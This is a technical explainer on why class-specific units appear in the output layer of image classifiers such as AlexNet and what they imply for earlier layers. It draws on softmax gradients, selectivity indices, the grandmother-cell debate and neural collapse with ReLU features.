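# Class-specific units near the output layer of classifiers, and why they say little about earlier layers

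## What is a class-specific unit, and where in a classifier is it found?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, called the layer's activity, and a unit is one coordinate of that activity. A class-specific unit takes a large value for pictures of one class, such as school buses, and a value at or near zero for all other pictures. Researchers have reported such units in many networks and have often treated them as clues to how a network works. How much such a unit reveals about the network depends on which layer it is in, because the last layer has exactly one unit per label, and training pushes each of those units towards its own label.

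### The last layers, in order

For example, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the classifier now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, each belonging to one of 1,000 classes. AlexNet has eight layers with adjustable weights. The first five are convolutional, so they slide small filters across the picture. The last three, usually called fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each, and fc8 has 1,000, one for each class.

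Take a single photograph that has already passed through the first six layers. At fc7, the last hidden layer, the photograph has become a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. None of them is negative, because AlexNet applies a rectifier (ReLU) to its hidden layers, a function that replaces every negative value with zero. The readout then computes one score per class:

$$o_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$$

Here $w_j$ is a list of 4,096 weights for class $j$, and $b_j$ is a single added constant. The score $o_j$ is the logit for class $j$, which is the value of that class's unit in fc8 before any further processing. Every fc7 unit has a weight to each of the 1,000 classes, so the readout has just over four million weights.

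Logits can be any real numbers, negative ones included, and they don't add up to anything in particular. Anyone who wants to read them as probabilities has to make them positive and make them sum to one. Bridle (1989), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, proposed doing both in one step, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

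He called this softmax because it keeps the values in the same order and acts as a smooth version of picking the largest. Applying a logistic function to each output separately would also give values between zero and one, but they need not sum to one. That suits independent yes-or-no questions better than a choice of one class out of many.

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. The logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the network predicts chicken. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all three would not change them. A logit of 2.2 can therefore go with a high probability for one picture and a low probability for another, depending on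 the other logits.

Training normally compares those probabilities with a one-hot target, a vector with a 1 in the place of the correct class and a 0 everywhere else. For the three classes above, the target for a chicken is (0, 1, 0). The target is itself a probability distribution, with all the probability on one class, and every pair of classes is equally far apart. Numbering the classes would put some pairs farther apart than others. If a shop numbered ten kinds of clothing from 1 to 10, an answer of 5.5 would fall halfway between a coat and a sandal, and the usual squared error would count some confusions as 81 times worse than others purely because of the numbering.

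The cross-entropy loss measures how far the softmax output falls short of the target. With a one-hot target, it reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the picture shows a chicken, and −log 0.10, or about 2.30, if it shows a dog. Bridle pointed out that if the network chose its answers at random, with the probabilities in its softmax output, minimising the total loss would maximise the chance of getting every training label right. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps against the gradient. At the logits, this gradient is the softmax output minus the target.

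### Units and the class selectivity index

What counts as a unit is obvious in a fully connected layer but is a matter of choice in a convolutional layer, where the same filter runs at many positions and produces a number at each. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters that each run at 169 positions, so it produces 43,264 numbers for each picture. Researchers usually count the whole output of one filter, called a channel or feature map, as a single unit, which gives conv5 256 units. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses this convention, as does *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) for ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with shortcut connections between its layers. The drawback is that researchers average over all positions to give a channel one value per picture, so a strong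 response to a small object in one corner shrinks to a weak average.

The measure that Morcos and colleagues introduced for these units, modelled on indices from neuroscience, is now a common one. One takes a set of test pictures, computes the unit's mean activity for each class, and finds the class with the highest mean, $\mu_{max}$. The mean activity over all the other classes is $\mu_{-max}$. The class selectivity index is

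$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit whose activation averages 10 for school buses and 0.5 for everything else scores (10 − 0.5) / (10 + 0.5), or about 0.90. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit active for only one class scores 1.

The index is less intuitive between those end points, as a few made-up units show. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with equal numbers of pictures.

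| Mean activity of the unit | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|
| 10 for one class, 0 for the rest | 1.00 |
| 10 for two classes, 0 for the rest | 0.998 |
| 10 for one class, 0.5 for the rest | 0.90 |
| 10 for 100 classes, 0 for the rest | 0.82 |
| 10 for 500 classes, 0 for the rest | 0.33 |
| 10 for every class | 0 |

The unit that responds equally to two classes scores as more selective than the unit with one favourite and a faint background response to everything. With a thousand classes, a second favourite barely raises the average over the other 999. With only ten classes, the unit with two favourites would score 0.80. An index of 0.9 therefore means something different in a ten-class network than in a thousand-class one. The index can also be low for a useful unit. The unit that is active for 500 classes scores only 0.33, even though its activity would halve the list of candidate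 labels. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index.

The formula also assumes that activity is never negative, which is true after a rectifier but not for logits. An output unit averaging 10 for its own class and −6 for the others would score 16 / 4 = 4, although the index should be at most 1. So the index can't be applied to logits without some modification.

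Other measures of selectivity exist, and they can disagree sharply about the same unit. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), for instance, builds its index only from the labels of the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. All such measures compare one unit's responses to many pictures. Especially at the output, this is easy to confuse with classification, which compares the responses of different units to the same picture.

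### Localist units and distributed codes

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, call a unit localist for a class if it responds more strongly to every member of the class than to any non-member. A single threshold on its response can therefore sort every picture correctly as a member or non-member.

A high selectivity index doesn't guarantee this. A unit could give 20 for half of the school buses, 0 for the other half, and an average of 0.5 for everything else. Its class mean would still be 10 and its index about 0.90, but it wouldn't respond to half of its class. A unit can also separate its class perfectly and have a low index. If it always gives between 10 and 11 for school buses and between 8 and 9 for everything else, with averages of 10.5 and 8.5, its index is about 0.11. That unit is localist, but it isn't class-specific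 because it responds strongly to everything.

Psychologists have also used the word "localist" more loosely. *Localist models in psychology* adapts Page's 2000 definition. A model is localist for words, for example, if each familiar word has at least one node that responds maximally to it. This definition doesn't require a gap between the lowest response to a class member and the highest response to anything else.

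The opposite of a localist code is a distributed one, and the contrast is much older than AlexNet. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) used the term "local representation" for the most straightforward scheme, in which a network has one computing element for each thing it represents. They observed that this simplicity had led many people to assume it was the best way to use such hardware. Touretzky and Hinton, describing a rule-following program built from a neural network, wrote that in a distributed code, activity in many units represents each symbol and each unit contributes to many symbols. One can identify the class from the whole pattern without any single unit being specific to it.

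By this standard a one-hot target is a local representation, since it has one place for each class. Whoever set up the training chose that code, but no one specifies the code in the hidden layers, such as what the 4,096 units of fc7 should do for a given picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared whole patterns in that layer, treating two photographs as similar if their lists of 4,096 numbers were close together. They found that the nearest neighbours of a dog or an elephant included dogs or elephants in quite different poses. This is good evidence that the layer carries information about what is in the picture, but it doesn't show how, since the distances would be small whether one unit represented the class or a thousand units shared it.

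### Why look at single units at all?

Researchers study single units partly for historical reasons. Recording from one neuron while showing an animal different stimuli has long been the basic method of neuroscience, and it has led to several Nobel Prizes, as Leavitt and Morcos (2021) note in *Selectivity considered harmful*. The method works even better on artificial networks because, as Gale and colleagues point out, a researcher can measure every unit's response to every training picture, which is impossible in a brain.

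The other attraction of a selective unit is that it is easy to name. "The cat neuron" sounds like an explanation and is easier to think about than a list of 4,096 numbers. In a post for general readers, Meta AI (2020) gives the examples of units in image classifiers that respond most strongly to Labrador retrievers, and units that track whether a product review is positive or negative in networks trained only to predict the next letter. A classifier with a Labrador class gets a training signal about Labradors from every photograph of one, but the letter-predicting network had no target for sentiment, so its sentiment unit can't be the result of such a label.

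The same post asks whether selective units contribute to a network's computation or are only a by-product of it. That is a reasonable concern about hidden units. A more basic concern about output units is that their preferences may only reflect the training labels.

### What "a dog neuron" means in different layers

Suppose that someone reports having found a dog neuron in AlexNet. Before deciding whether this is interesting, one needs to know the layer.

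If the unit is in fc8, we learn very little from the report. ImageNet's classes are finer than everyday categories like "dog" or "bus" (it has separate classes for school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so the unit would be the one for a particular breed, perhaps the flat-coated retriever. The position of the 1 in the target assigned that breed to that unit before training began. Gale and colleagues expected high selectivity in fc8 for this reason. Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer from their analyses "because by definition the output must be class selective in a classification task". *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) excludes the logits for the same reason.

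A dog neuron in fc7 would be a different finding from a dog unit in the output layer, because no one assigned a breed or anything else to any of fc7's 4,096 units. But only a weighted sum separates fc7 from the output units, which do have assigned classes. The wiring alone doesn't show whether the labels also shape individual units in fc7.

In conv5, the claim that a unit is specific to one class is harder even to state. Gale and colleagues generated artificial images that strongly activated each unit and asked people whether the images had an object in common. For one channel, conv5.183, every participant saw an object, and the agreed name was "dogs". The real photograph that activated the channel most strongly also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest mean activity was "monitor", which is possible because one photograph can produce the largest response while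 another class has the higher average. The channel is therefore a dog detector by two of the tests, but not by mean activity, which the class selectivity index relies on.

The term "class-specific unit" can therefore describe a consequence of the label format, a possible side effect of being next to the readout, or a disputed observation about a layer much further from the labels. This raises two questions. What does the training setup force on the units near the output, and under what conditions? If someone finds class-specific units there, what can they infer about how the rest of the network represents a picture?

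## Why must an output unit respond to its own class?

An output unit responds to its own class because training raises its logit on pictures of that class and lowers it on pictures of other classes.

### The gradient at each logit

Take one picture whose correct class is $c$. Writing out the softmax inside the cross-entropy loss, with natural logarithms, gives

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}} = \log \sum_k e^{o_k} - o_c$$

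Now change a single logit $o_j$ slightly and hold the others fixed. The derivative of the first term is $e^{o_j} / \sum_k e^{o_k}$, which is the softmax output $\hat{y}_j$ again. The second term contributes −1 if $j$ is the correct class and 0 if it isn't, so it contributes minus the target $y_j$. Together:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j} = \hat{y}_j - y_j$$

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) derives the same result in more steps, differentiating the loss with respect to every softmax output and then each output with respect to the logit.

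Training moves against the gradient. On a picture of class $j$, the target is 1, the gradient is negative, and a training step raises the logit. On any other picture, the target is 0, the gradient is positive, and the step lowers the logit. Softmax outputs are never exactly 0 or 1, so the direction depends only on the label, not on what the earlier layers have computed.

The size of the step depends on the network's current outputs. In the cat, chicken and dog example, the softmax outputs were 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the picture shows a chicken, the gradients for the three logits are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. If it shows a dog, they are 0.21, 0.69 and −0.90, so the step raises the dog logit a lot and lowers the chicken logit more than the cat logit, because most of the probability was wrongly on chicken. Once the correct output has reached 0.99, no gradient on that picture is larger than 0.01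 in magnitude.

Training can change the logits only through the weights, though. The gradient for the readout weights of class $j$ is $(\hat{y}_j - y_j)\,h$, where $h$ is the picture's activity in the last hidden layer (fc7 in AlexNet). A step on a school bus therefore adds a small multiple of that bus's fc7 activity to the school-bus weights. Since fc7 activity is never negative, this also raises the school-bus logit for every other picture that shares an active fc7 unit, including trolleybuses. Steps on trolleybus pictures then lower the school-bus logit again.

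At the start of training, these effects cancel out. With 1,000 equally common classes, every softmax output is near 0.001. Each school bus raises the school-bus logit with a strength of 0.999, while each of the 999 other pictures per school bus lowers it with a strength of 0.001. So training raises the unit's response to school buses relative to its response to other pictures, without making the unit more or less active on average.

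### A guarantee for softmax outputs

The gradient gives only the direction of training, so we need the final loss to know how far training gets. Suppose the loss on every picture in some set is below ln 2, about 0.693. The loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class, so that output must exceed 1/2 on every picture. The outputs sum to one, so the others must total less than 1/2.

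The school-bus unit, for example, is above 1/2 on every school bus in the set. On every other picture, some other unit is above 1/2, so the school-bus unit is below 1/2. A threshold of 1/2 therefore separates school buses from everything else in the set without error. The same is true of each of the other output units and its own class, so all of them are perfect localist units.

This proof does not depend on the hidden layers, so it would hold even for a network that had memorised randomly assigned labels, provided the loss was low enough.

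The guarantee covers only pictures with a loss below ln 2, usually training pictures. A misclassified picture always has a loss of at least ln 2, so the guarantee can't cover every picture in a test set if the classifier makes any errors on it. An average loss gives a weaker guarantee. If the average is 0.05, at most 0.05 / 0.693, or about 7%, of the pictures can have a loss of ln 2 or more.

With three or more classes, even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that an output unit is more active on every picture of its own class than on pictures of other classes. Suppose the softmax outputs are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for a picture of class 1, and 0.45, 0.52 and 0.03 for a picture of class 2. Both pictures are classified correctly, but unit 1 is more active on the second. This can't happen with two classes, because unit 1 is above 1/2 on correctly classified pictures of class 1 and below 1/2 on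 those of class 2.

Even a poor thousand-class classifier can have a class selectivity index close to 1 at its softmax output. Suppose that training has settled and that the bias $b_j$ is free to adjust. The average of $\hat{y}_j - y_j$ over the training set is then zero, so each unit's average output equals the share of pictures in its class. With 1,000 equally common classes, that share is 0.001. If the school-bus unit averages only 0.10 on school buses, its average over the other 999 classes must be about 0.0009, and its index is at least (0.10 − 0.0009) / (0.10 + 0.0009), or about 0.98.

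### Why raw logits are less constrained

None of this automatically applies to logits. A two-class network could give logits of (5, 4) on a picture of class 1 and (9, 10) on a picture of class 2. It classifies both pictures correctly, but unit 1's logit is 5 for its own class and 9 for the other, so anyone who recorded only that logit would call it a class-2 unit. Unit 1's softmax outputs are 0.73 and 0.27, which is higher for its own class as expected, and the loss on each picture is 0.31, well below ln 2.

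A classifier can therefore label every picture correctly without each logit unit being selective for its own class across pictures. In the example, every logit is higher on the second picture, but this doesn't affect the loss because softmax removes the shared increase.

How much the logits can drift together in this way depends on the training. For any picture, the softmax outputs and the target each sum to one, so the gradients at the logits sum to zero. *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) gives the gradient for a target with any total as the softmax output times that total, minus the target, which also sums to zero. The gradient for each class's readout weights is its logit gradient times the same $h$, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes too. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of the weight vectors, $\sum_j w_j$, at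 its random starting value.

Weight decay removes it. This common addition to training shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and for the sum of the weight vectors no gradient works against the shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, for example, each step multiplies the sum by 0.99995, and after 100,000 steps less than 1% of it is left. The logits then add up to nearly the same constant on every picture, namely the sum of the biases. (Optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, so the gradients no longer cancel exactly along the way. But if the decay is part of the loss, the weight vectors still sum to zero at any point where training comes to rest.)

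With two classes, this constraint is enough to make each output unit respond to its own class. If the logits always sum to zero, they are $(a, -a)$ on any picture. The network picks class 1 when $a$ is positive and class 2 when it is negative, so if it classifies every picture correctly, its first logit is positive on all of class 1 and negative on all of class 2. The logits (5, 4) and (9, 10) are no longer possible together, because their sums, 9 and 19, differ.

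With three classes, an output unit can respond more strongly to a picture of another class than to one of its own, even when the classifier labels both correctly. For example, the logits could be (1, 0, −1) on a picture of class 1 and (2, 3, −5) on a picture of class 2. Both sets sum to zero and both losses are below ln 2, but unit 1 outputs 1 for its own class and 2 for class 2.

What would rule this out is a limit on how much the logits vary from picture to picture. Let the smallest margin be $m$, meaning that the correct logit beats every other logit on the same picture by at least $m$. If the $K$ logits sum to zero, the correct one is always at least $m(K-1)/K$. If no correct logit exceeds $M$, then no logit on a wrong class exceeds $M - m$. Every logit unit is therefore localist if

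$$M < m\left(2 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The largest correct logit on any input has to be less than about twice the smallest margin. The three-class example fails this condition because it has a margin of 1 and a largest correct logit of 3. A real network would probably fail too, since a set of photographs tends to include easy ones with very large logits and hard ones with tiny margins.

The gap between logits and outputs is specific to softmax. If each output unit had its own logistic function and its own yes-or-no loss, its output would depend only on its own logit. A total loss below ln 2 on every picture would then force each logit to be positive on its own class and negative on all the others.

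### An output unit's errors are the network's errors

One might still test an output unit as one would test a hidden unit, by counting how often it responds to its class and how often it responds to something else. Suppose the unit counts as responding when it is the most active output unit, which is also how the network chooses its answer. Here is a made-up set of results for 100 pictures of each animal:

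| Picture shows | Answer: cat | Answer: chicken | Answer: dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Chicken | 1 | 97 | 2 |
| Dog | 15 | 1 | 84 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix, and people routinely compute one to see what a classifier gets wrong. The cat unit's hit rate is 90 out of 100. Its false-alarm rate is 16 out of 200, or 8%, and 15 of the 16 false alarms are dogs. Reporting that the cat unit is also somewhat selective for dogs would only restate that the network called 15 dogs cats, which the table already shows.

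Testing only selected pictures can make the result even less informative. Gale and colleagues analysed AlexNet's hidden units using only the pictures that the network had classified correctly, 721,536 out of about 1.3 million. This is reasonable for hidden units, because a correct classification doesn't determine how any one of them responds. But if the output units were tested on the same pictures with the criterion above, every one would have a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms, even though AlexNet misclassified over 40% of the full set.

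### Could a classifier do without selective outputs?

For softmax outputs, we can prove a version of Leavitt and Morcos's claim that the output must be class selective "by definition". Suppose every output unit had a class selectivity index of zero, so that its average output was the same for every class. With $K$ equally common classes, the average probability given to the correct class would be $1/K$. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, the average cross-entropy loss would be at least $-\log(1/K) = \log K$. A network that ignored the picture and gave every class the same probability would have a loss of exactly $\log K$. With ten classes, $\log K$ is about 2.30, so any network with a lower average loss must have some selectivity in its softmax outputs.

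Leavitt and Morcos sensibly exempted the logits when they added a term to the loss that raised or lowered class selectivity. A strong enough penalty on selectivity at the softmax output would have prevented the network from learning to classify, whereas whether a hidden layer needs selective units is an open question.

### What the wrong-class outputs carry

The output units' preference for their own class seems rather uninformative, but their responses to other classes can tell us more. Every photograph of a chicken has the same label, (0, 1, 0). For one such photograph, the softmax outputs are 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the output for cat is about twice that for dog. Another photograph of a chicken might reverse that order.

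The label didn't determine this order. With a one-hot target, the loss on a picture depends only on the correct output, so it would be the same whether the remaining 0.31 were split equally or went entirely to the dog unit. (Label smoothing, which replaces the zeros in the target with small equal values, does favour an equal split.) How the network divides the remainder depends on the activity the picture produces in the last hidden layer and on the weights learned from all the other pictures.

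Knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, uses this. The small network's targets are the large network's softmax outputs, often in place of some or all of the one-hot labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the same mathematics works for a target such as (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), so the gradient is still the output minus the target, here the small network's output minus the large network's. Engineers often divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax, so that the smaller outputs count for more. A temperature of 2 would change 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10 into about 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20.

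Psychologists have made a similar point about localist units in brains. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) imagines a cell that responds most strongly to his great-aunt. Because she looked like his grandmother, the cell would also respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, but it would hardly respond to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell's activity would therefore help to distinguish his grandmother from Giant Haystacks, although the cell stands for neither.

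Page used this to dispute Abbott, Rolls and Tovee's conclusion that face-responsive neurons in monkeys use a distributed code. They had recorded from 14 of these neurons and found that the number of faces one could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Page replied that a localist code would produce the same growth, because each cell's weaker responses give partly independent information about any face, and he supported this with a simulated localist network for recognising faces. If he is right, the pattern of activity across AlexNet's 1,000 output units could likewise identify an animal that isn't among its 1,000 classes, which would make the layer a distributed code for anything outside those classes.

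### Output units in the grandmother-cell debate

Page's great-aunt example is part of a long argument over "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one familiar person or thing. Much of the evidence comes from artificial networks, but their output units generally play little part in the argument because the modeller chooses what they stand for.

Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, defend distributed codes and say that one main aim of their approach is to "discover rather than stipulate representations". A one-hot output layer is clearly stipulated. They also insist that a code is localist only relative to a particular set of things. They discuss an older model of reading whose letter units are localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several of them and each letter occurs in many words. Similarly, AlexNet's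 output is localist for school buses and trolleybuses, but no single unit stands for buses in general.

Page recalls that modellers who favoured distributed codes often gave their networks localist input units, for instance one per speech sound. They dismissed this as a convenience, and everyone agreed that the real question was whether the network contained localist units for words. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, similarly reserves the name "localist model" for networks with at least one hidden layer designed to be localist, so an ordinary image classifier doesn't qualify, regardless of its output layer.

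The output code is a free choice, as a simulation in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (Vankov and Bowers, 2017) shows. A network was trained to sort 500 input patterns into 50 categories. It had 50 output units, enough to give each category its own, but the target for each category was instead a random pattern with half of the output units on. A unit that learned its targets perfectly would respond to around 25 of the 50 categories and have a class selectivity index of about 0.34, even in a network that categorised every pattern correctly. Vankov and Bowers then looked for localist units only in the hidden layer, where the training targets did not specify how each unit should respond.

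A selective unit can also learn to match its target perfectly without affecting what the network does. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, describe an imaginary machine that takes a customer's medical measurements and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. Four output units control the serving, and a fifth only sets the colour of a small light to match the food. Training adjusts the weights into the fifth unit in exactly the same way as the weights into the other four. An observer could tell from the fifth unit's activity what the customer will get, but removing the unit would not change any meal.

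The output units of a classifier affect its answer, because the answer is read from them. Deleting the school-bus unit from fc8 stops the network from answering "school bus" but leaves the other 999 logits unchanged. Thomas and French say they know of no patient who lost the ability to recognize one familiar person or object and nothing else, and they count this against the idea that recognition in the brain depends on a few grandmother cells. Deleting an output unit has such a narrow effect in a classifier simply because engineers gave each answer one unit.

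The distinction between output and hidden units matters most for the claim that networks learn localist codes on their own. Bowers (2017) makes this claim in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, and his main examples are hidden units. He also cites activation maximisation, the technique used to generate the artificial images that Gale and colleagues showed to people. He takes a recognisable object in such an image as a sign that the unit has learned to code for something meaningful, but acknowledges that most of the recognisable images came from output units. Those images should count for very little in his argument. A recognisable lighthouse from the lighthouse output unit tells us something about what the network treats as a lighthouse, but whoever wrote the list of labels decided that the network would have a lighthouse unit.

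## Does training also force class-specific units in the last hidden layer?

Training does not generally force class-specific units in the last hidden layer. A classifier can label every training picture correctly, with a loss close to zero, while every unit in that layer responds to several classes. But when training continues long enough, the layer often settles into a very regular arrangement called neural collapse. If the layer's activity also can't be negative, that arrangement can leave each unit active for only one class. This outcome requires several conditions, and real networks usually meet only some of them.

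### What correct classification requires

A picture of class $c$ gets the right label if $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ is larger than $w_j \cdot h + b_j$ for every other class $j$. Classifying all the training pictures correctly requires only that the classes be linearly separable in the last hidden layer, meaning that a single set of weights and biases meets this condition for every training picture.

Here is a made-up layer with four units and four classes, in which all pictures of a class produce the same activity:

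| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit responds equally to two classes and has a class selectivity index of 0.5. If the readout weights for each class equal that class's row in the table and there are no biases, the correct logit is always 2 and no other logit exceeds 1, so the network makes no errors. Multiplying the weights by ten brings the loss on every picture below 0.0001. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy and a tiny loss without any class-specific units in its last hidden layer.

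The gradient shows why hidden units have more freedom than output units. On a picture of class $c$, training pushes the activity of hidden unit $i$ in proportion to

$$w_{c,i} - \sum_j \hat{y}_j\, w_{j,i}$$

where $w_{j,i}$ is the readout weight from unit $i$ to class $j$. The push is upwards if the unit's weight to the correct class is larger than its average weight, with each class counted according to its softmax output. An output unit gets its direction straight from the label, but a hidden unit gets it through weights that training is changing at the same time. Unit 1 in the table has high weights to both A and B, so training raises it on pictures of both.

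### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to this layer when training continues after the network stops making errors on its training pictures. An earlier theorem by Soudry and colleagues described the readout that gradient descent eventually finds, but it treated the layer's activities as fixed. Papyan and colleagues wanted to know how training arranges those activities.

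They trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Every class had the same number of training pictures, the targets were one-hot, and the training used cross-entropy loss and weight decay. It ran for 300 passes through the pictures on ImageNet and 350 on the other collections. For each of the 21 combinations of network and collection, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates, which came to 480 trained networks, and kept the one with the best final test error. They then passed the training pictures through saved copies of the network from different stages of training and recorded the last hidden layer. Four things happened together:

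1. The activities of all pictures in a class shrank towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, after subtraction of their overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles. With $K$ classes, the cosine of each angle approached $-1/(K-1)$, which is as far apart as $K$ vectors can all be from each other. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
3. The readout weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's centred mean.
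4. The network's answer came to agree with a simpler rule, which is to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle between any two vectors in the simplex frame is 120 degrees with three classes, about 96 degrees with ten, and just over 90 degrees with a thousand.

Papyan and colleagues tracked the shrinking by comparing the variation within classes to the variation between class means. This ratio kept falling well after training accuracy had reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet), which they counted as the start of the terminal phase. The share of test images on which the nearest-mean rule disagreed with the network also fell towards zero. This is quite strong evidence that the pattern is common in image classifiers trained this way.

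However, all four properties are about distances, lengths and angles, not individual coordinates, so none of them is about individual units. The definition of a simplex frame that Papyan and colleagues use explicitly allows the arrangement to have any size and orientation.

### A model in which the activities are free

Explaining collapse in a full network is hard because the activities depend on millions of weights in earlier layers. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed ignoring those layers. In their unconstrained features model, the optimiser can freely set both the readout and the last-hidden-layer activity for each training picture. Kothapalli's (2022) review, *Neural Collapse*, explains that this is justified because a network flexible enough to classify its training set perfectly might be able to produce almost any activities in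 that layer.

Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, write the problem in a general form. With $K$ classes, $n$ pictures per class, and $h_{k,i}$ as the activity for picture $i$ of class $k$, a common version is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Wh_{k,i}+b,\,y_k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{k,i}\|h_{k,i}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

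The first term is the average loss. The other terms penalise large readout weights, large activities and large biases. The constants $\lambda$ set the strength of each penalty.

The penalties matter a great deal. Without them, cross-entropy has no minimum once every picture is classified correctly, because scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. Squared error without penalties has infinitely many minima. Tirer and Bruna point out that many of these aren't collapsed, and that gradient descent from an ordinary random start typically ends at one of those. Mixon and colleagues did get collapse without penalties in a small simulation (three classes, three pictures each, 15 units), but only by starting very close to zero, and the collapse was more exact the closer they started.

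A penalty on activity pulls the activities of a class together. If two pictures of the same class have different activities, replacing both activities with their average lowers the sum of their squares. It can't raise the total cross-entropy on the two pictures, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the activity for a fixed readout. Any solution with such a difference can therefore be improved, so at the minimum all pictures of a class must have the same activity.

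The arrangement of the class means is harder to derive. Tirer and Bruna cite several proofs that these means form a simplex frame at every global minimum when the loss is cross-entropy with the usual penalties and activities can be positive or negative.

### Why collapse doesn't fix the units

Suppose that someone has found a minimum of this model. Take any rotation $R$ of the last hidden layer, and apply it both to every activity and to every class's readout weights. The dot products don't change:

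$$(Rw_j)\cdot(Rh) = w_j \cdot h$$

The logits and the loss therefore stay the same. Rotations also preserve lengths, so the penalties don't change either, and the rotated version is an equally good minimum.

But the units can look very different. Suppose the means for three classes are (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Each unit is positive for one class and negative for the other two, which someone might well report as a class preference. A suitable rotation turns these means into (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0). The second unit is now zero for class 1 and has opposite values for classes 2 and 3, while the third unit is zero for all three classes. The lengths and angles are unchanged, and the network gives the same answers with the same confidence.

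Plain gradient descent doesn't favour one of these versions over another. If the model's starting values come from a bell curve with the same width in every direction, every orientation of the final arrangement is equally likely. With ten classes and several hundred units, a typical unit's ten class means would look like ten random draws from a bell curve. One class would have the highest mean only because any ten numbers have a largest one. On average, that mean would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the middle, and the runner-up about 1.0.

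So when activities can be positive or negative, collapse determines how the class means are arranged relative to each other, but not what any single unit does.

### What ReLU changes

A ReLU layer can't produce negative values, so most rotations of its activity are impossible. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) solves the model with the extra condition that no activity is negative. It assumes at least as many units as classes, cross-entropy loss, no biases, and penalties on both the readout and the activities. At every global minimum, all pictures of a class have the same activity, and the mean activities of different classes are at right angles. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) gives a different proof of the same result for equal-sized classes.

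Right angles have a strong consequence when no number is negative. For two classes $k$ and $l$, the dot product of the means is

$$h_k \cdot h_l = \sum_i h_{k,i}\,h_{l,i} = 0$$

The sum is zero and none of its terms is negative, so every term must be zero. This means that no unit is active for both classes. Since this is true of every pair of classes, each unit is active for at most one class. Hong and Ling state this themselves, writing that each unit's row in the matrix of class means is a one-hot vector multiplied by a non-negative number.

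An active unit in this model gives the same positive value for every training picture of its class and zero for all the others, so it is localist on those pictures and has a class selectivity index of 1. The last hidden layer resembles a second copy of the labels, even though no one assigned its units to classes.

For example, suppose three classes have the means (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, √2, √2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), which all have length 2 and are at right angles to each other. Unit 1 belongs to class 1, units 2 and 3 to class 2, and unit 4 to class 3. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees would turn the first mean into (√2, √2, 0, 0) and the second into (−1, 1, √2, 0). A ReLU can't output −1. Replacing it with zero would give (0, 1, √2, 0), which is shorter and no longer at a right angle to the rotated first mean.

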